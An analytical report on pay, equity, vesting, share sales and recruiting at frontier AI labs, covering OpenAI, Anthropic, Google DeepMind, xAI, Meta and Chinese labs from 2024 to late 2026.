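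Some of these bands are too wide to give a candidate much idea of what they would get. Google's bands usually cover a single grade, whereas xAI used the same band for jobs of quite different seniority. Google DeepMind's staff receive Alphabet shares, which they can sell on the stock market once they vest. In 2025, a dollar of that equity was worth more to a cautious employee than a dollar of equity in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were all private at the time.

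Websites such as Levels.fyi collect pay figures from employees and usually include equity, so they reflect total pay more fully than visa records do. But employees choose whether to report, and someone with a large new grant may be more eager to report than someone whose grant has lost value. Two people can also value the same private shares at different prices.

Alphabet and Meta also have to publish the pay of their median employee, which in 2024 was $331,894 at Alphabet and $417,400 at Meta. The rule counts a share grant in full in the year the company makes it, even if it vests over four years. More importantly, both figures cover all staff across the group, more than 180,000 people at Alphabet, and neither company publishes a median for its AI researchers.

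Once it lists, Anthropic should eventually publish a comparable figure for median pay. Smaller companies that list can avoid this by claiming "emerging growth company" status, but Anthropic did not check that box on the cover of its filing. Under the existing rules, its first median would cover 2027 and appear in 2028. SpaceX is also listed now, but its workforce is largely people who build rockets and satellites, so a company-wide median would be of little use to someone considering a job at xAI.

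### Pay in the Chinese labs

Published pay figures for Chinese labs come mostly from job advertisements and the press, and they show pay rising steeply from one tier to the next. Wallstreetcn reported a daily rate of 5,000 to 6,000 yuan for doctoral interns, or about $700 to $860 at seven yuan to the dollar. Over 250 working days, that would be 1.25 million to 1.5 million yuan, though few interns work a full year.

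In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised permanent jobs for deep learning researchers at 80,000 to 110,000 yuan a month, with fourteen months' pay a year. The extra months serve as a year-end bonus, a common arrangement in China. The maximum was 1.54 million yuan a year, or about $220,000. An intern on 6,000 yuan a day in 2026 would have earned almost as much for a full year's work. This is probably both because advertised pay was well below what the best candidates could get and because the market rose very quickly in the year or so between the two figures.

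Well-known researchers and team leaders earn far more, if press reports are right. In late 2024 Chinese media reported that Xiaomi had offered about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year to Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models. She later joined Xiaomi, but neither side confirmed the sum. Zhou Chang, the Alibaba researcher who went to ByteDance, reportedly received an eight-figure package, somewhere between 10 million and 100 million yuan.

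At the top of the market, a Wallstreetcn headline refers to annual pay above 100 million yuan (about $14 million). The report's unnamed recruiters have a reason to overstate pay, because recruiters often earn a percentage of the pay they arrange. The figure plausibly describes a few offers to people who can lead large training runs, but it is much weaker evidence of what such people normally receive.

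If the tiers are roughly right, the best-paid training lead earns about 65 times as much as an established researcher paid DeepSeek's advertised maximum. Part of that gap arises because the two figures come from different dates and types of evidence. The rest is consistent with the superstar theory of pay.

### The figures side by side

| Employer | Amount | What it measures | Period | Kind of evidence |
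|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $1.5 million a year | Mean stock expense, all staff | 2025 | Leaked investor document |
| OpenAI | $292,115 a year | Mean base salary, 29 technical staff | Early 2025 | Visa record |
| OpenAI | $295,000–$440,000 a year | Base salary, research scientist | 2025 | Job advertisement |
| Anthropic | $106,920 a month | Mean employee expense, all staff | Third quarter of 2026 | Press calculation from company filing |
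| Anthropic | $387,500 a year | Mean base salary, 14 technical staff | Early 2025 | Visa record |
| Anthropic | $315,000–$560,000 a year | Base salary, interpretability researcher | 2025 | Job advertisement |
| Google DeepMind | $166,000–$244,000 a year | Base salary, US research post | 2025 | Job advertisement |
| Alphabet | $331,894 a year | Median total pay, whole group | 2024 | Company filing |
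| Meta | $417,400 a year | Median total pay, whole group | 2024 | Company filing |
| xAI | $180,000–$440,000 a year | Base salary, many technical jobs | 2025 | Job advertisement |
| DeepSeek | Up to 1.54 million yuan a year | Salary with year-end bonus, researcher | Early 2025 | Job advertisement |
| Chinese labs, interns | 5,000–6,000 yuan a day | Pay of doctoral interns in core areas | 2026 | Press report |
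| Chinese labs, top tier | Over 100 million yuan a year | Largest packages | 2026 | Press report |

OpenAI's figure in the second column is more than three times Meta's, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's is a mean and Meta's is a median. A few very large packages can pull the mean far above the median. At a hypothetical lab with 100 employees, where 90 are paid $500,000 a year, nine are paid $2 million and one is paid $80 million, the mean is $1.43 million but the median is $500,000. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how unequal its grants are, so its median could be close to $1.5 million or a small fraction of it.

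The figures also cover different groups of people. Meta's median employee might work on advertising software or content moderation. Anthropic's mean includes lawyers and salespeople, who in most technology companies earn less equity than researchers do, so its researchers probably cost more than $106,920 a month on average. No average is public for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI division.

Anthropic employees' holdings show how unevenly equity can be distributed. On the day of the listing, the press reported that these holdings were worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Much of this was in options with such a low exercise price that Anthropic probably granted most of them when it was far smaller. But at least four-fifths of the people working there in September 2026 had joined after the end of 2024, when it had 940 staff. The typical employee's holding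 is therefore probably worth much less than $44 million, though it could still be very valuable.

### How a grant's value moves away from its recorded cost

A company normally fixes the expense of a share grant on the day of the grant, but the employee gets whatever the shares are worth later. When a share price rises as quickly as Anthropic's did in 2026, the company's accounts can greatly understate what employees received.

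In February 2026, Anthropic was valued at about $350 billion for its employee share sale. In May, investors valued it at $965 billion. If the share price rose in proportion, an engineer who received $1 million of shares in February would have held about $2.8 million of shares in May.

This sum, which many employees would do in their heads, gives too high a figure because Anthropic issued new shares to investors in both months, making each old share a smaller part of the company. With February's new shares included, the company was worth $380 billion at the same share price. In May it raised another $65 billion. Sacra gives the $965 billion as a post-money valuation, so the shares that already existed were worth $900 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Their price had risen by a factor of 900/380, or 2.37, and the grant was worth about $2.4 million. Any shares issued to staff or to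 other companies in the meantime would lower this a little further.

The grant's value kept rising after May. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Its shares closed on their first day at just over $97, about 17 per cent above the offer price of $83 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By the simple method, the grant was worth $4.3 million at the offer price and $5 million at the close. Allowing for the new shares sold in February, May and November reduces these figures to about $3.5 million and $4.1 million.

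Even the lower figures assume that the valuations in February, May and November all counted shares in the same way, which may not be true. On 11 November EconoTimes gave a target valuation of $1.02 trillion for a price range of $70 to $78. The final price was 6 per cent above the top of that range, but the reported valuation was 47 per cent above the target. Most of the difference must come from counting more shares, probably including those that employees had a right to receive or buy. An employee who knows the number of shares in a grant can avoid this problem by multiplying that number by the share price. A candidate whose offer states only a dollar amount would need to ask for the number of shares and the price the company used.

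In Anthropic's accounts, the February grant would still cost $1 million, normally spread over the four-year vesting period at $250,000 a year. At the first-day closing price, a quarter of the grant was worth about $1 million to the engineer, four times that year's recorded expense. But with a one-year vesting cliff, none of the grant would have vested by November, so the engineer would not yet have had the money.

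The engineer would have gained less if the grant had been in options on the same $1 million of shares. With an exercise price equal to the February share price, the engineer would have had to pay $1 million in May for shares worth $2.4 million, so the options would have been worth about $1.4 million. To make up for this, companies usually grant options on more shares than they would give outright.

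The same calculation also applies when a share price falls. If an employee accepted $1 million of shares at the first-day closing price and the price went back to $83, the shares would be worth about $860,000, but the company's recorded expense would still be $1 million. This is one reason to compare offers using a range of future share prices. An offer of $600,000 in cash and $400,000 in equity can be better than one of $300,000 in cash and $900,000 in equity if the second company's shares halve, and considerably worse if they double.

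### Offers without negotiation

Anthropic says it does not negotiate pay with individual candidates. It assigns each candidate a level, and the level determines the pay. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described this system on the Big Technology podcast in July 2025, while Meta was trying to recruit Anthropic's staff. He said Anthropic would not respond to Meta's offers individually, and argued that it would be unfair for two equally skilled people to earn very different amounts because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick one of them.

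Under Anthropic's policy of not negotiating pay, some people will leave or turn down an offer that a little bargaining would have improved. But the policy could save the company a lot of money, because candidates have nothing to gain by holding out for more if they know a lab never improves its offers. Matching one outside offer would also give every colleague at the same level a reason to seek one. The policy serves both fairness and Anthropic's self-interest, so its adoption is weak evidence of which mattered more.

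There is little public evidence on how strictly Anthropic keeps to fixed pay for each level. The visa records show its technical staff on salaries from $300,000 to $690,000, which is compatible with fixed pay if the levels are far apart. A recruiter who can't raise the pay for a level might still place a sought-after candidate one level higher. Testing this would require the levels, grants and experience of people hired at about the same time, and only Anthropic has that data.

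Fixed levels also equalise pay only on the day of the offer. If a company sets grants in dollars, an engineer granted $1 million at the February share price gets 2.37 times as many shares as one granted $1 million at the May price for the same job and level. At any later share price, the first engineer's grant is worth 2.37 times as much as the second's. That gap is larger than most candidates could hope to gain by negotiating.

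## How vesting rules and share sales keep people or let them leave

After two years, the engineer in the earlier example still has 2,400 unvested shares, worth $720,000 at $300 each. They vest at a rate of $360,000 a year, and the engineer would forfeit them by leaving.

Suppose a rival offers the same salary and its own standard grant of $480,000 over four years. Each grant was worth $480,000 when it was made, but the rival's would bring in only $120,000 a year, so the engineer would be $480,000 worse off over the next two years by moving. The rival could make up that loss with a one-off payment of $480,000 or by tripling its grant.

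Unvested shares that have risen in price therefore give people more reason to stay than a new grant equal to the shares' original value, because they are now worth more. A new grant of $720,000 vesting over two years would keep the engineer just as well. If the price fell to $50, the unvested shares would be worth $120,000 and the rival's standard offer would be a raise.

The gap is wider with options. When Anthropic listed, each employee option at the average exercise price carried a gain of about $80, so an employee who gave up 10,000 unvested options would lose about $800,000. If a rival granted that employee 10,000 new options on $83 shares at an exercise price of $83, they would yield no gain unless the share price rose.

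Share prices within an industry tend to move together, so unvested shares often gain value when rivals are raising their offers. The economist Paul Oyer, in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004), suggested this as a reason to give shares to ordinary staff, who have little effect on the share price.

A rich rival can still recruit people by compensating them for the shares they forfeit when they leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their compensation. Altman returned within days, so it is unknown whether Microsoft would have covered the full value of their OpenAI equity. Rivals often replace forfeited shares with new shares that also take years to vest, so recruits who leave early would forfeit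 shares again.

Unvested shares probably do more to keep ordinary engineers than famous researchers. A lab that values a researcher at $130 million a year can easily pay an extra $720,000 to replace the shares they would forfeit by leaving their employer. For a typical engineer, that sum could exceed what the lab would gain by hiring them instead of the next candidate.

Two studies of other industries measured how vesting affects departures. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) covers more than 700 American companies that let all their options vest early because of a change in accounting rules. Their chief executives' voluntary departure rate rose from 6 to 19 per cent. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) covers large option grants to ordinary employees. Fewer people left in the first years after a grant, but departures rose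 in the third year by about as much as they had fallen. These results suggest that vesting mostly delays departures. If the same holds at the frontier labs, a company that wants to keep people has to go on making new grants.

### Shorter cliffs and payments to stay

A vesting cliff does most to keep people in their first months, but it also makes an offer riskier to accept. A recruit from another lab gives up unvested shares there and then works for up to a year before any new ones vest. If the new employer dismisses them in that time, they lose both.

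In April 2025 OpenAI cut its vesting cliff for new staff from twelve months to six, and in December 2025 it told staff it was abolishing the cliff, The Wall Street Journal reported. xAI had made a similar change in late summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the December change was meant to let new people take risks without fear of losing their job before their first shares vested. Competition is an equally plausible motive, because Google and Meta already let new shares vest without a one-year cliff, which gave candidates a safer alternative to OpenAI.

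Under the old rule, the engineer in the example would have left with nothing after eleven months. With a six-month cliff, they would have kept 1,100 shares. With no cliff, someone who left after five months would keep 500. Abolishing the cliff helps a company recruit from its rivals, but it also makes it cheaper for a rival to hire that person away a few months later.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google DeepMind had made extra share grants outside the normal yearly round to compete for researchers, and had shortened vesting on some packages from four years to three. With the shorter schedule, a $1.2 million grant vests at $400,000 a year instead of $300,000, but finishes vesting a year sooner.

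Labs have also offered particular people money to stay. According to the same Reuters report, OpenAI offered retention bonuses of $2 million and additional equity of $20 million or more to some researchers who had shown interest in joining Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up. Some had to stay only one more year to receive the whole bonus. The figures came from unnamed people and are for offers, not confirmed payments.

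In August 2025, just before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI announced bonuses for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff, The Verge reported. Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers a few weeks earlier, and Altman told staff that the company had been reviewing technical pay because of "movement in the market". The largest awards were in the middle single-digit millions of dollars. OpenAI planned to pay the bonuses quarterly over two years, in cash, shares or both, so they worked much like vesting. Someone with a $2 million award who left after a year would forgo $1 million.

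### OpenAI's sale of October 2025

In October 2025, investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought $6.6 billion of shares from current and former OpenAI staff in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. CNBC reported that OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so holders sold about two-thirds of the authorised amount.

About 600 OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion in total, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a commentary that the Chinese business site 36氪 republished from a WeChat account. On those numbers, the average seller received $11 million before tax. The 75 people at the limit received $2.25 billion, or 34 per cent of the money, and the other 525 shared $4.35 billion, or about $8.3 million each. The number of sellers is rounded, and with 650 sellers the second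 average would be about $7.6 million.

Neither average describes a typical OpenAI employee. The company had about 4,000 staff in 2025, and some sellers had already left, so at most 15 per cent of the staff sold shares. Most of the others had joined too recently to have held their shares for the required two years.

36氪 also claims that the rule shut out everyone hired after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This could be true if the two years ran from the date of vesting, since someone hired in December 2022 with a one-year cliff would have received their first shares in December 2023. If the two years ran from the date of the grant, anyone hired before October 2023 could have sold. The number of sellers favours the second reading. OpenAI had only 375 staff in February 2023, so a sale limited to people hired before ChatGPT's release would have needed more than 200 former employees to reach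 600 sellers.

### The sales of 2026

In OpenAI's next large share sale, in August 2026, the company itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to 智通财经's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report based on unnamed sources. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) credits the story to Bloomberg. OpenAI had already held at least eight sales in five years, in which employees received more than $9 billion, according to figures from The Information cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The buyback probably raised that total to more than $16 billion.

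The reported valuation of $852 billion included $122 billion that investors had put in by March 2026. Without that money, the company was valued at $730 billion, so each share had risen by at most 46 per cent since October. Someone who sold $30 million of shares in October gave up as much as $14 million by not waiting until August.

When outside investors buy employees' shares, the sale costs the company almost nothing, but in August OpenAI had to buy them with its own cash. The company had consumed $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026, according to 智通财经, so the buyback cost nearly as much as it would consume in six months at that rate. That is a lot to spend on vested shares, which the sellers would have kept even if they left.

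Anthropic has held fewer sales than OpenAI. The first was in May 2025 and the second was a tender offer in February 2026. 智通财经 reports that staff sold less in the second than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, possibly because some expected a better price after a listing. The final amount is not public. Wilson puts share sales by early employees and investors at the two companies at a combined $14 billion over five years. Subtracting the $9 billion or more that went to OpenAI's employees leaves at most $5 billion for all other sales, including both of Anthropic's, which is consistent with staff selling less than investors wanted.

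A shortfall doesn't show how many people refused to sell, because many could have sold a little each or a few large holders could have sold nothing. The gain for those who waited was mostly on paper. Because of the limit on first-day sales, someone who had kept $1 million of shares in February could raise only about $350,000 at the offer price in November, while a colleague who sold the same amount in February already had $1 million in cash.

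### What early cash does to retention

Staff who can sell their shares have one less reason to leave. At a private company, they can owe tax on shares before they can sell any, and those who want to buy a house may envy friends at Google, who can sell their shares as soon as they vest. Wilson reports that Javier Avalos, who runs the private share sales data company Caplight, said a company comes under pressure to arrange sales once its staff have held vested shares for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic have acted against unauthorised private sales, which makes staff more dependent on company-organised sales.

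The same cash also weakens the incentive to stay. An employee who sells vested shares would still forfeit the unvested ones by leaving, but the loss is easier to bear. Giving up $2 million of unvested shares matters much less to someone who has just received $20 million than to someone with $100,000 in savings. The wealthier employee can also afford to start a company, take a long break or accept a lower salary for work they prefer.

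Limiting how many vested shares employees can sell gives them little financial reason to stay. A researcher with $100 million of vested shares who sells $30 million still holds $70 million, so they have a reason to want the company to do well. But they would keep those shares if they left.

Nobody has published evidence on which effect was larger at OpenAI. Comparing the later resignation rates of sellers and non-sellers would be misleading, because people who already plan to leave have an extra reason to sell. OpenAI has the records for a fairer test, which would compare people who met the two-year rule by a few weeks with people who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in their later departure rates would probably be due to the sale.

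The rule may also have affected staff who missed out. 36氪 argues that later recruits resented colleagues who had become rich, and that OpenAI had to offer these recruits very high cash pay or better treatment in future sales. It gives no evidence for either claim, but later recruits did have less to gain. Someone who joined at a valuation of $500 billion needs the company to reach $5 trillion for a tenfold return.

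### The exit agreements of May 2024

How vesting and share sales affect an employee's decision to stay or leave depends on whether the employee owns the vested equity outright. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI's agreements gave the company ways to take vested equity away.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Staff who did not sign a release within 60 days could lose all their vested equity, which then consisted of rights to a share of OpenAI's profits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned the month before, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

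Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. On 22 May Piper published documents from the company that administered the equity. The documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023, included the power to take equity back. His signature made it harder to accept that he had not known about the provision, though it does not prove that he had read or remembered it.

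The documents also showed that OpenAI could exclude former employees from share sales. That threat mattered almost as much as the threat of canceling their equity, because someone shut out of every sale may have no other way to cash out. CNBC reported in June that in earlier sales OpenAI had let current staff sell up to $10 million each but former staff only $2 million.

OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of the first article. On 23 May it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the promise not to criticise the company unless that promise was mutual. In June it also set the same limit on share sales for current and former staff. Former employees could take part in the August 2026 buyback.

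The damage to trust is difficult to measure. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, had resigned in the same week, so their exits could also explain any rise in departures. There is better evidence that the episode changed what staff asked for. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or to punish critics through their vested equity. The Washington Post reported that in July whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements.

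Anthropic had used similar promises, though there are no reports that it threatened to take away vested shares. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements, which pay departing staff for signing, had barred them from criticizing the company. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the promise against anyone who raised safety concerns.

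### Stock-market listings and limits on selling

When a company goes public, it loses much of its control over when staff can sell their shares, because they no longer need the company to find them a buyer. Companies normally delay this with a lock-up, an agreement that existing shareholders will not sell for a set period after the listing, often about six months. Anthropic considered both a longer lock-up and letting some shareholders sell in the listing itself, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

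The final terms release shares in stages over about a year. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the first stages given in the prospectus. The values below use the $83 offer price.

| Earliest date of sale | Maximum number of shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | $26 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion |
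| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |

The first stage covered current and former employees and consultants, as well as directors and officers other than the founders. Together they could sell up to 10 per cent of their locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). This implies that the group held about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares. How much they sold is unknown, but even if everyone had sold the maximum, their sales would have been only 37 per cent of the 857 million shares traded that day.

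The four stages from December to February appear to be mainly for other holders. Staff can sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). An employee with 10,000 vested shares could sell 1,000 on the first day and 3,500 more in early 2027, but would have to wait until later that year to sell the other 5,500. Until then they bear the risk that the price will fall. The shares fell 9 per cent, to $88.30, on the second day of trading.

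The founders, by contrast, sold shares in the offering itself and together received nearly $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). Fore puts each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion, so they sold only about 1.4 per cent of their combined holdings.

The lock-up also covers former employees, so an engineer who resigns can sell vested shares on the same dates as one who stays. It therefore gives nobody a direct reason to stay, but it does delay when many people will be rich enough to leave without worrying about money. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees, more than half of the staff, hold more than $10 million each. If early cash does make people leave, the effect at Anthropic should begin to appear in 2027, as the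 lock-up limits expire.

OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer for a public market, and until the company lists they will depend mainly on share sales that it arranges. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft listing documents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Its advisers later told Altman that he could list in 2026 at a lower valuation or wait until 2027, and he refused to accept less than $1 trillion, 智通财经 reports. By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was still trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, after investors showed too little interest in a larger round at a higher valuation. OpenAI has not published any proposed limits on employee selling.

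## Hiring whole teams: Meta's 2025 campaign, licence-and-hire deals and new laboratories

An employer that hires a whole team gets its members' individual skills and knowledge, as well as the habits that let them work quickly together, such as knowing whose code needs a second check or how to settle an argument halfway through a training run. It can also start work without months of separate recruiting.

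Research on Wall Street stock analysts suggests that such habits matter. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed more than 1,000 leading analysts from 1988 to 1996. Those who changed firms performed worse for at least five years, and the decline was steepest among those who moved without colleagues or joined weaker firms. But analysts who can persuade colleagues to follow them may be better at their jobs, so the study doesn't prove that moving together limited the decline.

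Recruiting a group can also be easier than recruiting its members one by one. Suppose a project needs five particular people, and each has a 50 per cent chance of accepting an offer. The lab would get all five only about 3 per cent of the time if they decided independently, but 50 per cent of the time if they agreed to go or stay together.

AI researchers sometimes move in groups. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google in Zurich, then moved as a group to OpenAI in December 2024 and to Meta in June 2025. Later the same week, Meta signed four more OpenAI researchers in a single day (Gurman and Wagner, 2025).

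A team also brings its own way of working, which may not suit the new employer. In late June 2026 Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up, but by the beginning of October it had let them go. Only Meta's account is public. A Meta spokesman said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) and blamed a clash of working styles (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*).

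### Meta's recruiting campaign

Meta began its hiring campaign after Llama 4, the family of models it released in April 2025, was poorly received. The company had plenty of money and computing power but a weak reputation among researchers, so the campaign is the clearest available test of how well pay alone can attract them.

The first and largest payment came in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, the data-labelling company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. The price implied a value of about $29 billion for the whole company, which investors had valued at $13.8 billion a year earlier. At the earlier valuation the stake would have cost $6.8 billion, so Meta paid about $7.5 billion extra, partly for Wang and the colleagues who came with him. The premium for people was probably smaller than that, because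 the valuations of AI companies rose during the year.

Mark Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He met researchers at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto and sent messages to others, one of whom thought the message was a hoax and did not answer for several days. He also tried to buy companies, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Ilya Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, but its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta. Nat Friedman, Gross's partner in a venture fund, also joined Meta, and Meta spent more than $1 billion buying out the fund, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026).

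Kan and colleagues write that Meta had hired at least 14 researchers by the end of June. Most came from OpenAI and a few from Anthropic and Google. Others turned Meta down. The Wall Street Journal reported that some doubted the quality of Meta's AI work or worried about its constant restructuring. It also reported that some expected conflict with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought large language models were the wrong route to human-level AI.

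### The reported offers

The best-documented nine-figure offer went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, worked on an open model called Molmo and co-founded a start-up with about ten employees. According to The New York Times, Meta offered him about $125 million over four years. He declined, met Zuckerberg and then accepted about $250 million over the same period. The figures came from unnamed people, and the $250 million is the package he agreed to, which may differ from what he has received.

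Spread evenly over four years, Deitke's $250 million package comes to $62.5 million a year. Meta planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, according to TNW's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). If a fifth of that served AI research, Deitke would justify his pay by making that research about 0.25 per cent more productive. Outsiders cannot tell whether he does, but the package could look reasonable to Meta on this scale, even though it was enormous for one person.

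The most widely repeated figure, a "$100 million signing bonus", has weaker support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering many OpenAI staff such bonuses and even more in yearly pay, but that none of its best people had accepted. Altman was trying to keep his employees, so he had reasons to make a rival's offers sound excessive and the people who took them sound second-rate.

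Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was being dishonest. According to The Verge, he said that only a few people being considered for senior leadership roles had received offers of that size, and that the money was a mix of different kinds of pay, not a signing bonus. Beyer wrote publicly that he and his two colleagues from Zurich had not received $100 million for signing. His denial covers only the three of them, but no recruit has publicly confirmed receiving such a bonus.

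A recruit gets a signing bonus at the start, but one who leaves after a year would keep only a quarter of a share grant that vests evenly over four years. The evidence supports packages of $100 million or more over several years for a few people, but not the claim that Meta routinely paid that much up front.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier spent 11 years at Meta, reportedly received an even larger offer. After Mira Murati refused to sell the company, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its employees, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that Tulloch's offer could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over six years if he earned the highest bonuses and Meta's shares did exceptionally well. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch declined, and at first none of his colleagues left either,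 according to TheFly.

He joined Meta in October 2025 on terms that remain undisclosed, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. Several later accounts conflated his hiring with the earlier offer. TNW wrote in April 2026 that he had reportedly received the $1.5 billion package, and he is almost certainly the recruit whom Kabir described as leaving after a year with a package worth more than $1 billion. Nobody has shown that he ever had such a package. Even if he had accepted the original offer and it had vested evenly, he would have received at most about $230 million in eleven months.

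Tulloch's initial refusal is good evidence that some researchers will turn down very large sums. It is less clear why he later joined Meta. Meta may have improved its offer, or he may have become less happy at Thinking Machines, whose spokesperson said only that he was leaving for personal reasons. Four other members of the start-up's founding team had also gone to Meta by the following April. This is consistent with people following a trusted colleague, but the offers might have persuaded each of them separately.

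### Who stayed and what they built

Some recruits soon left. In August 2025 Meta confirmed that Ethan Knight had left within weeks of joining TBD Lab, the small group building its main language models (The Decoder, 2025). Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal also left the wider superintelligence division.

Meta also came close to losing one of its most important hires. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Shengjia Zhao, one of the four who had signed together, threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. Its spokesman said that Zhao had led the group's science from the start. That could be true, and the title may also have helped to keep him. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) reported the appointment less than a month after Zhao's hiring became public. If the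 Financial Times account is right, the money that persuaded Zhao to join was not enough to keep him.

Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving Meta. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his exit until the company launched Muse, its personal AI agent, the day before. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, but *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* (TNW) noted that neither company had confirmed this and no outlet had established why he left. His departure therefore doesn't show whether he was unhappy with Meta or preferred another job.

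Meta was still attracting people. Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and moved to Meta in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Meta has not published how many of its 2025 recruits remain, and the number can't be worked out from well-known departures because the press rarely reports that someone has stayed.

The division's models are another way to judge what Meta bought. The first, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Meta founded the division. Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that it trailed two Chinese open models of about the same age, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They called this arguably a step backwards, since two of Meta's Llama 3 models had been the best open models at their release.

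Meta improved quickly after that. Kan and colleagues briefly tested Muse Spark 1.1 before its release in July and judged it roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 for general work as an agent. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so on this rough measure Meta was about five months behind. The testers found that Muse Spark 1.1 tended to ignore warnings in code instead of fixing them, and they did not plan to switch any of their own work to it. Gergely Orosz, a software engineer who writes an industry newsletter, reported in *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave* that Meta's model was seventh on an independent ranking that summer, ahead of Google's Gemini. By December the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

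Money therefore helped Meta rebuild a weak research group and produce a competitive model in about a year, which few companies have done, but Meta had not taken the lead. Pay only partly explains either result, because Meta was also buying enormous amounts of computing power. In July Kan and colleagues projected that by the end of 2026 Meta would have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic, though it uses much of that for advertising and recommendations.

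### The effects of reorganisation

Meta reorganised its AI work repeatedly while it was recruiting. In August 2025 it split the new division into four groups and dissolved the team that had built Llama. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs. LeCun left in November after Meta asked him to report to Wang. He later told the Financial Times, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." LeCun had long disagreed with Meta's focus on language models, so the new reporting line was probably not his only reason for leaving.

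A much larger upheaval followed in May 2026, when Meta began laying off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff, and moved about 3,000 engineers into a new group that creates tasks for training AI models. The group included 70 per cent of Meta's recent graduate hires. Gergely reports that the engineers had almost no notice and no say, and that many of their colleagues, including some whom Meta had not moved, started looking for other jobs.

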